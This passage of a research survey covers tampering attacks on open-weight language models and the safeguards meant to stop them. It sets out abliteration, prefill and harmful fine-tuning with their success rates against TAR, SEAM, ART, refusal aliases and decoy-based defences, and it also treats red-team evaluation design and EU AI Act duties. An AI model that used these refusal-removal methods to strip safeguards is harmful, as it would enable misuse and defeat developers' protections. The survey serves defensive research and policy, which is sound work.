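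On Llama 2 7B, the strongest fine-tuning attack cut the average score on four general tests from about 51% to below 30%. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%, and they report that none of their main attacks met both conditions. In a separate test on kinds of harm not covered in SEAM's training, the weakest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%, which just meets their definition.

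Both methods assume that the attacker will train the model on harmful examples. TAR trains the model only against fine-tuning attacks, and Tamirisa and colleagues say explicitly that they consider no other attacker. SEAM's trap works only if someone follows the harmful gradient. AntiDote, a newer method by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, uses a second network that learns to produce malicious weight changes, but it is also designed for an attacker who fine-tunes.

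A pretrained model already contains a lot of harmful information, so an attacker may only need to stop it from refusing. The assumption would be reasonable if attackers had to teach the model that information.

### Removing refusals without training

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) applied TAR and SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models with abliteration and prefill. The abliteration attack removed the refusal direction from one layer at a time, at three strengths, which gave 96 edited versions of each 32-layer model. The attack counted as successful on a request if an automatic grader judged the answer from any of the 96 versions harmful.

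The paper describes both attacks as inference-time attacks, but the researchers made the abliteration edit in the weights, so only the prefill is pipeline tampering in the strict sense. A hook on the same matrices could make the same change, so the results should carry over. These are the attack success rates on three public sets of harmful requests:

| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration, best of 96 |
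|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None added | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None added | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM gave very little protection against abliteration. TAR did much better on BeaverTails, but its 26% attack success rate is hard to interpret because the unedited model apparently got one try per request, while the attacker got 96. If the grader wrongly accepted 0.3% of harmless answers, and its errors were independent, 96 tries would make about 25% of requests look like successes even if the model never helped.

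Results with fewer tries give a better idea of what abliteration itself does. Kuo and colleagues picked versions either at random or by how well they had worked on separate validation prompts:

| Requests | Safeguard | 1 at random | 1 chosen | 5 chosen | 20 chosen | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 4% | 58% | 69% | 72% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 4% | 84% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
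| | TAR | 13% | 30% | 47% | 55% | 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 5% | 8% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| | TAR | 30% | 40% | 56% | 68% | 77% |

One well-chosen edit breaks SEAM on BeaverTails, so the high figure is not an artefact of the scoring. Against TAR, one chosen edit does barely better than no edit on BeaverTails, but on AdvBench it raises the success rate from 4% to 30%. Abliteration therefore does weaken TAR, but the BeaverTails figures are poor evidence for this.

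The two tables also give different results for TAR. The full search succeeds on 62% of AdvBench requests and 33% of HarmBench requests in the main results, but on 68% and 77% in the budget comparison. These figures should match, because the paper describes both as the same search. The BeaverTails figures do match, but a later experiment in the paper, with a different grader and different BeaverTails prompts, reports an 83% success rate against TAR. I therefore trust the finding that TAR is vulnerable much more than any estimate of how vulnerable it is.

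TAR's resistance may also come partly from damage to the model. Llama scored 68.0% on MMLU without a safeguard, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. The resistance doesn't extend to every model family, since abliterating a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model with TAR succeeded on 76% of BeaverTails requests.

Prefill was much less effective than abliteration on the 8-billion-parameter models, but Kuo and colleagues used one generic opening for every request. FAR.AI's much larger study found that generic openings work far less often than tailored ones, so the prefill results probably understate the risk. The same generic opening mattered more on smaller models. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, adding it to abliteration raised the success rate from 41% to 80%.

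*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, which reports the same two attacks on the same benchmarks, concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". If the defences were shallow only in that they affected just the first few tokens, prefill should have worked better than it did. The abliteration results suggest the broader problem that models still have the knowledge after their refusals are removed.

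*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested a wider range of safeguards. Its three models were Qwen3.5-9B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers worked on safety during pretraining. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with prefill, and the other removed refusals by changing the model's activations. Harmful answers increased substantially, although neither attack changed the weights.

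### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues propose a repair called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to a different attack. During training, ART computes a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the original weights to make those answers less likely in the abliterated model:

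Loss = −γ_1 log CE(θ′, harmful answers) + γ_2 CE(θ, refusals)

Here θ′ denotes the abliterated weights, and γ_1 and γ_2 set the balance between the terms. CE, the cross-entropy, is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The first term therefore makes harmful answers improbable after abliteration, and the second keeps refusals probable before it.

The researchers compared ART with the other safeguards on Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuning attack used a mixture of one-tenth harmful and nine-tenths harmless examples:

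| Safeguard | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART makes abliteration less successful but has no effect on fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gives some protection against both, but abliteration still succeeds two-thirds of the time. On the small Gemma model, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%.

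In Kuo and colleagues' tests, SEAM hardly helped even against fine-tuning, the attack it was built for. Wang and colleagues had reported a harmfulness score of only 9.5% after fine-tuning on data that was one-fifth harmful. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on different data and attacked a different model, which may explain the gap. If so, SEAM's protection depends heavily on its set-up, which makes it hard to rely on.

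### Hiding the refusal direction

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tries to stop attackers from finding the refusal direction in the first place. Truong's method makes the same subtraction as abliteration but then writes something else in its place. For a single refusal direction r and a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

W′ = W − r rᵀW + a rᵀW

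Whenever the original matrix would have written r, the new one writes a, a small random "alias". Truong then edits the later matrices that read from the residual stream so that they respond to the alias roughly as they used to respond to r. The model should still refuse, but an attacker who compares its internal values on harmful and harmless requests gets a weaker signal. The method needs no further training.

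Truong measures the effect with a refusal score, which is higher when a model retains more of its refusal behaviour:

| Model | Before abliteration | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B with aliases | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1 | −16.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B with aliases | 7.2 | −1.3 |

On Llama, the method lowered the grade-school maths score only from 70.2% to 68.8%. On Gemma, where it made the bigger difference, that score fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. It is also hard to tell how much misuse the aliases would prevent, because the paper's figures for harmful answers appear to describe the models before abliteration, and a higher refusal score doesn't show how many dangerous requests the attacked model would still answer.

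### Giving the attacker wrong answers

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that attackers will remove refusals. Its method trains a model to behave normally until someone abliterates it, and then to give fluent answers that get a critical detail wrong.

A harmless experiment on Qwen3-14B shows that a model can learn such a condition. Russinovich trained the model to write a marker phrase while hooks simulated abliteration. The trained model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of answers normally and in 99.98% after a real abliteration attack. When the training used the same constraints but no simulated abliteration, the model wrote the phrase in 78.31% of answers normally and in 0.14% after the attack.

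The actual defence begins with decoys, which are hazardous answers with one critical element falsified. Its first training stage minimises

L = L_decoy(θ′) + L_refuse(θ) + 2 · KL(θ, θ_0)

The first term teaches the model under simulated attack (θ′) to write decoys. The other two apply to the model in its normal state, preserving its refusals and keeping its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model, θ_0. In the second stage, Russinovich attacks the current model, samples 16 answers per request, and uses DPO to train it to prefer answers with fatal errors over usable ones.

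Seven of the eight models met the targets set in advance. After abliteration, between 51% and 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, according to an AI judge. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defence. An ordinary safety test would not detect these flaws, because the attacked models comply with almost every request.

An attacker can sample many answers and combine the details that recur most often. With 64 answers per request, this recovered a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B, though the test used only 24 requests per model. On Qwen3.5-27B, the defence therefore makes single answers unreliable but does little to stop an attacker who samples many.

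Refusals and maths scores stayed close to the original, but gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values about five percentage points more often on harmless laboratory questions. Some wrong answers may be more dangerous than right ones. An audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended ones. People who download an abliterated copy for innocent reasons would also get confident but false answers without knowing why.

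### Attackers who know the defence

A safeguard for open weights has to work against attackers who have read the paper describing it. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the TAR paper's own fine-tuning attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, and the published result did not hold up. The best run of each attack brought accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions back above 60%, close to the level before TAR was applied.

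They then looked at why TAR had seemed to work. In the failed attacks, the training error jumped during the first few steps, apparently because huge gradients damaged the model. Starting the fine-tuning more gently made the attack succeed consistently. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss partly because the alternative only disrupted an attacker's early steps, but the released model seems to have depended on much the same effect.

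One of Qi, Wei and colleagues' tests involved no training. WMDP's standard procedure presents each question without a chat template and checks which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. On this test, the first released TAR model scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing. When the researchers used Llama 3's official template and read the full written answers, it scored above 45%. The model had kept knowledge that the standard test could not detect, and a routine change to T was enough to reveal it. A later version fixed this problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

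They recommend that researchers state exactly which attackers a safeguard should stop, just as a safe may be rated to resist common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They also object to averaging results across many similar attacks, since an attacker needs only the best one.

By this standard, ART would fail against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker could fine-tune the model, and even the abliteration that ART trains against succeeds at least about half the time. ART also simulates removal from only one layer at a time, while an attacker could edit many at once.

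Refusal aliases also seem fragile, although the evidence is thinner. Truong tested them only against standard abliteration. Truong followed good practice by recomputing the refusal direction after applying the defence, but used the standard method, which the aliases are designed to defeat. If the model still refuses, the refusal signal must still reach later layers in some form, and an informed attacker could look for it there.

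Fool's Gold has had much harder tests. Five variants of refusal removal failed to restore reliable answers, and so did attempts to find and remove a "decoy direction". Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance left most answers flawed, since a convincing decoy earns the same reward as a correct answer. Fine-tuning on harmless examples cut the fatal-flaw rate on Qwen3-14B from 83% to 42%, but the answers mostly became vaguer, and the share of critical details they got right stayed at about 16%.

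The defence is much weaker if the attacker has another source of information. Fine-tuning the attacked model on answers from a different uncensored model cut fatal flaws to 30% and raised the share of correct details to 38%, still below the 53% for an abliterated model that never had the defence. An attacker who has the other model might therefore do better to use it directly.

Fool's Gold also does not protect against some pipeline changes. Its training simulates abliteration with hooks, so it should cover an attacker who uses hooks instead of editing weights. But the decoys appear only after refusal is removed inside the model. When Russinovich left the defended model unmodified and used jailbreak prompts, it refused only 1.7% of requests and answered about as accurately as the original model. Prefill and changes to the decoding settings would presumably get around the defence in the same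 way.

These safeguards are useless if the developer has already released an unprotected version of the same model. Truong and Russinovich both present their methods as steps to take before a model's first release.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*TamperBench* (2026) notes that safeguards can go beyond refusal. A developer can also try to ensure that the model has no dangerous knowledge to reveal. Methods such as TAR attempt this after pretraining, by "unlearning". Qi, Wei and colleagues propose a test for these methods. If the knowledge is gone, fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain it should not bring it back. TAR failed this test, because training the model on the biology text it was supposed to retain restored most of its accuracy on the hazardous questions. RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal values for harmful text toward random noise, failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless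 examples.

The alternative is to leave the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filter first flags documents with at least two terms from a blocklist. The stricter version removes all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A gentler version, used for the final phase of training, passes flagged documents to a small classifier and keeps those it labels harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

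Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text did not improve their answers about biological threats, whereas it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text. This was an easier test than the one TAR failed, because Wikipedia is further from the forbidden subject. But the filtered models also resisted direct retraining on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

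This kind of protection should also do better against pipeline tampering. Prefill, decoding settings and removal of the refusal direction all change which of its possible answers the model gives. Trained refusals are vulnerable to this because the model can still produce the harmful answer. If the weights don't contain a fact, a new template or a different number of loops can't supply it, and neither can a hook unless the attacker already knows what to insert.

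The experiments only partly test this reasoning. The attack closest to an activation hook optimised changes to the models' internal values while they answered. The filtered models resisted it when they judged each answer separately, but it was surprisingly effective when they saw all the options at once. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack improved how the models guess at multiple-choice questions. Combining filtering with circuit breaking improved resistance to this attack, so the two methods seem to complement each other.

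Filtering fails when the operator supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together. An operator could therefore get around the filter by connecting the model to a search tool. They argue that if a search finds the information, a person could have found it without the model. That is fair for single facts, but a capable model might still help by combining many sources or explaining how to use them.

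More training could also restore what the filter removed. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than the ability to run more steps. The WMDP datasets and tests, which contain fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make. How much data an attacker would need is still unknown.

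Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose developers had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of the training data, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, but not a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to comply, because a model can learn that from almost any text. A filter might keep a model from explaining how to modify a virus but not from writing a threatening letter or a fraudulent email.

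The filtered models were also small, had no instruction tuning, and were tested only on proxy knowledge. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing material from the general biology it retains, and these experiments can't show how soon that would happen.

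## How red teams test open-weight models for tampering

A red team attacks a model to find its weaknesses. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, so a red team should change it too. Developers have not always done this. Che and colleagues point out that Meta reportedly released Llama 2 and Llama 3 without testing them against tampering.

### Lost refusals and dangerous capability

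A refusal test counts how often a model tries to help with harmful requests, and a capability test measures how good that help is. A low capability score can mean either that the model refused or that it couldn't do the task.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on tests in biology and cybersecurity for different reasons. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training removed its refusals and improved its biology, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. In simulated computer networks, the model never refused to attack, but it lacked the skill to score above zero without hints. Removing refusals would therefore make the model more dangerous only in biology.

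### Do tampering attacks predict prompt attacks?

Che and colleagues tampered with models to measure the risk from open weights directly and to estimate how well a model would resist prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The main experiment in "Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B. It tested eight versions per method, saved at different stages of training, and a public release of TAR, for a total of 65 models. The experiment ran 11 attacks on each model. Five were prompt attacks, one written by hand and four found by automated search. Of the six tampering attacks, two added a disturbance to the model's activations, one pruned 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it.

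The score was accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, so this was a capability test. These are the results for the best version from four of the methods:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM, which trains the model to imitate ignorance | 24% | 38% | 71% |
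| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking had removed nearly all of the knowledge. TAR held up best, but it damaged the model so much that the model often had trouble producing fluent text.

Fine-tuning was especially effective and took little compute. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, so these methods had hidden much of the knowledge instead of removing it. The paper says all its fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, but its list of settings includes runs of up to 50. Even 50 steps take far less compute than the automated prompt searches, some of which ran the model thousands of times.

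The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The researchers then tried a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, whose details were kept secret from team members outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A fine-tuning result is therefore a fairly good cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, but the five exceptions show that prompts can sometimes do better.

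Activation attacks were less powerful, but models that were more vulnerable to them also tended to be more vulnerable to the five ordinary prompt attacks. Only vulnerability to pruning and to fine-tuning on harmless text still correlated clearly with vulnerability to the institute's attack. The researchers predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under four other attacks. Including tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83.

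All 65 models came from the same Llama model, and most were snapshots from eight training runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. Success on WMDP also poorly predicted scores on a different biology test. In a smaller experiment on refusals, tampering worked against all nine models, but nine was too few to establish whether the success of tampering predicted the success of prompt attacks.

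### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt to standardise tampering tests. It applies nine attacks to 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model. Two of these use only harmless data, to imitate an operator who weakens safeguards by accident. The ninth attack changes the model's activations while it runs.

For each model and fine-tuning attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different training settings. A Bayesian search program used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. The settings included the learning rate, the number of steps and the chat template format.

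A grader scored the answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its help was. The researchers also measured general ability on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They discarded any trial in which that score fell by more than 10% of its original value and kept the most harmful of the rest. A model that started at 45% could therefore fall to 40.5% without being discarded. The sampling error on 560 questions is about two points, so the researchers could wrongly keep or discard a borderline trial.

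Without the rule, the search can choose a model that complies with any request but is no longer useful. When the researchers selected only for harmfulness, fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A less capable model can also appear safer. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had a lower average harmfulness score than Qwen3-8B-Base (0.76 against 0.84) because it gave worse help, even though the two models refused about equally often.

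All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. These are the averages for the malicious fine-tuning attacks:

| Attack | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, small set of added weights | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
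| Jailbreak-tuning, changed style | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning fine-tunes a model on harmful requests that all contain the same jailbreak, so that the model learns to obey it. The "competing objectives" version, which presents the request as educational, was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models. But it beat ordinary harmful fine-tuning by only 0.02 on average, and the other two versions did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The finding that jailbreak-tuning is usually the most severe attack therefore applies only to the competing objectives version, and only by a small margin.

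The activation attack adds artificial token vectors that the researchers optimise to produce harmful answers. It raised harmfulness only mildly in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each run used seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run, so the researchers took one configuration from earlier work instead of searching over 40. The lack of a search may partly explain the mild effect. None of the nine attacks removes the refusal direction, so the result is also weak evidence about the hooks operators are most likely to use.

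*TamperBench* also tested seven defences, including TAR. None reliably withstood the full set of attacks, though some worked against a weaker attacker. After the researchers tuned the settings of a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B, an attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data raised the harmfulness score to 0.07, compared with 0.56 on the undefended model. Full-strength fine-tuning still raised it to at least 0.82.

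### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*TamperBench* measures whether a tampered model complies with harmful requests and how capable it is in general, but not whether its help would enable a serious attack. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure that before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

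The red team trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, they trained it further with a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols with planted errors. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal and 264 practice hacking challenges.

The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the four main tests and lower on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. The cybersecurity training produced no clear improvement. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group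 reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level either.

Wallace and colleagues tested some changes to how the model runs, all meant to get more ability out of it. Taking the most common of several answers did not improve the biology results, and having the model choose among several possible next steps helped only slightly in cybersecurity. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. The study did not report tests of hooks, prefill, altered templates or a reduced number of experts.

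METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it adopted nine. One recommendation was to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability, and OpenAI responded with results for a version trained only to stop refusing. METR was less satisfied with the criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them. The review did not cover the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text.

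### Does fine-tuning make pipeline tests unnecessary?

If a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss is not capable enough to be dangerous, a version with a tampered pipeline probably isn't either. When training has already cut refusals to almost zero, a hook or a prefill can barely reduce them further. Pipeline changes also often damage the model. In FAR.AI's tests, for example, skipping gpt-oss-120b's reasoning stage lowered its maths score, whereas fine-tuning removed refusals without a similar loss.

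However, the study doesn't establish an upper bound in the strict sense. Let C(m) be the model's dangerous capability after modification m. Testers try a set M of modifications and report the best result, but attackers can choose from a larger set A:

max C(m) over M ≤ max C(m) over A

The reported result is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. It is a good estimate only if the testers were at least as skilled and well funded as the attackers. OpenAI used its best training methods, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and their tools simple, and better software for splitting up tasks might have raised the scores. An attacker could add such software to the pipeline and gain the missing capability without further training.

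Fine-tuning also isn't always the strongest attack on refusals. In Kuo and colleagues' tests of models defended with TAR or SEAM, abliteration succeeded more often than fine-tuning. As developers get better at resisting fine-tuning, a test that uses only fine-tuning will become a worse guide to what attackers can do.

A worst-case study also can't replace tests for accidental tampering. In the loop-count experiments, an operator who was only trying to save computation could lose the model's refusals. A developer could show that its model is too weak to help build a weapon and still not know whether the model refuses to help with fraud when it runs on half the usual experts. OpenAI's study covered biology and cybersecurity, and its conclusion does not apply to harms that need little expertise.

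Fine-tuning can make most pipeline tests redundant for judging whether a determined attacker could reach a dangerous level of capability. Developers still need pipeline tests to check whether their advertised safeguards work for ordinary operators.

### What developers tested in 2026

Standard tests at default settings no longer distinguish well between leading models. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with Claude. Claude and the Kimi and Nemotron models refused 96–99% of HarmBench requests, and none of the stored jailbreak prompts from another benchmark worked on them, but DeepSeek did worse. These benchmarks are public, and developers have had plenty of time to train against them.

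Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models beyond their default settings before releasing them. Because users can train refusals away, the company adversarially fine-tuned variants of Inkling and Inkling-Small, according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. FAR.AI also tested for dangerous weapons and cybersecurity capabilities, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. The company released Inkling's weights in July but held back Inkling-Small's until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

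The external testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models. Where they tested safeguards, they did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing models. Matching existing models is a low standard for safeguards, since FAR.AI's own prefill attacks succeeded on nearly every request to many of those models. Wallace and colleagues also warn that if each release is compared with the last, small increases in risk could add up to a dangerous level even if no single release stands out.

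Adversarial fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it doesn't show whether the model still refuses under a new template or a configuration that is cheaper to run. One company's practice also isn't good evidence of what other developers do. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo in December, it compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Mistral Large 4. Each of these can run under many configurations that its developer did not choose.

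### Choosing which configurations to test

The three research efforts left most of the pipeline alone:

| | Weights | Activations | Decoding | Template | Architecture settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Pruning and fine-tuning | Two attacks | None | None | None |
| *TamperBench* | Eight fine-tuning attacks | One attack | None | Varied only with fine-tuning | None |
| Wallace and colleagues | Training for compliance and capability | None | Repeated attempts and voting | None | None |

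The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of settings. Suppose a developer wants to test five settings: the template, the temperature, top-p, the number of experts per token and the numerical precision of the weights. If each has a default and two alternatives, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Testing every combination on 100 harmful requests, with 20 answers to each request to allow for the randomness of sampling, requires 486,000 answers.

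Changing one setting at a time takes far fewer tests. It requires one test of the defaults and two for each of the five settings, or 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 configurations and 22,000 answers. But it never changes two settings together, so it misses any failure that depends on both. In FAR.AI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, for example, the standard prefills and skipping the reasoning stage each succeeded on less than a third of requests when used alone, but combining them succeeded on every request.

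There are ten ways to pick two of the five settings, and each pair of settings has nine combinations of values, which makes 90 in total. One-at-a-time testing covers only 50 of them. A better choice of 11 configurations covers all 90. Write 0 for a default and 1 and 2 for the alternatives, with one digit for each setting:

- 00000
- 01112, 20111, 12011, 11201, 11120
- 02221, 10222, 21022, 22102, 22210

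In any two positions, all nine pairs of digits appear at least once. If a model fails whenever two settings take particular values, this set will include that combination. Eleven configurations picked at random would include it about 73% of the time, and changing one setting at a time would never include it if both values differ from the defaults.

In the better set, every configuration except 00000 changes four settings, so a tester who finds a failure needs further runs to locate the cause. The set can also miss failures that occur only when three settings have particular values, since it includes only 110 of the 270 possible combinations of three, compared with 70 for one-at-a-time testing.

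The most important configurations to test depend on the actor. For accidental tampering, testers should start with what operators use, such as the defaults of popular programs, common quantised formats and the less resource-intensive settings that guides recommend. For deliberate tampering, they could run the 11 configurations above and then search around the worst results, as *TamperBench* does with training settings. They should also check the model's general ability each time, because a broken model can appear safe or dangerous depending on the grader.

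These counts assume that each setting has only a few possible values. Templates and hooks are programs and can be written in a practically unlimited number of ways, so testers still need to compare the template and code with the developer's originals.

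## Release rules and laws for open-weight models

No red team can test every template or hook that someone might write after a release, so it matters who is responsible for untested configurations. Laws on AI models place most duties on the original developer. When duties shift to someone who changes the model, the shift often depends on how much computing power that person used for training. Pipeline tampering involves no training, so it would not shift any duties under such a rule.

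### Who counts as modifying a model in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates both AI models and the AI systems built from them. The duties for models fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. When a developer uploads weights to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository.

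Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also write technical documentation, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. Only providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents.

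The Commission estimates the training compute of a conventional model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly those of Llama 3 8B, this gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. If such a model meets the Act's definition of open-source, these rules don't require its developer to test whether it refuses harmful requests. Many experiments on pipeline tampering used models of this size or smaller.

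Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

Fine-tuning that removes refusals doesn't come close to this. Arditi and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one GPU to fine-tune Llama 3 8B until it complied with most harmful requests. If the GPU ran at half of a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, figures the Commission uses in one of its own examples, that is

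600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations

The threshold is about 800,000 times higher. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach it and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

A pipeline change adds even less training compute. For models without systemic risk, training compute means only the compute that directly contributes to updating parameters. Finding a refusal direction requires running the model on a few hundred prompts or more, but this updates no parameters, and neither does editing a template or lowering the number of experts. The definition for systemic-risk models also includes other work that improves a model's capabilities before deployment, but these changes would still add almost no compute.

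The compute test in the guidelines is only indicative, so a regulator could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, regardless of the compute used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves much less room for that argument, because it says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

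It is also doubtful whether changing the pipeline modifies the *model*. The Act treats a model as one part of an AI system, and a template or decoding rule could easily count as another part of the system. In that case, the modifier rule wouldn't apply even if the change had a large effect.

When someone combines the weights of several models, the Commission counts the compute used to train all of them toward the combined model's total. The guidelines don't specify whether the same applies when measuring a modification. If it does, a loader that mixes matrices from two published models could meet the one-third test without any training, while ten minutes of harmful fine-tuning would not.

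The Commission shifts duties to the modifier above the threshold because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk. By that logic, the original provider should foresee smaller changes, and would remain responsible for pipeline tampering if the model poses systemic risk. The rules on general-purpose models don't make anyone responsible for such tampering with smaller open-source models.

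### What the Code of Practice expects developers to assume

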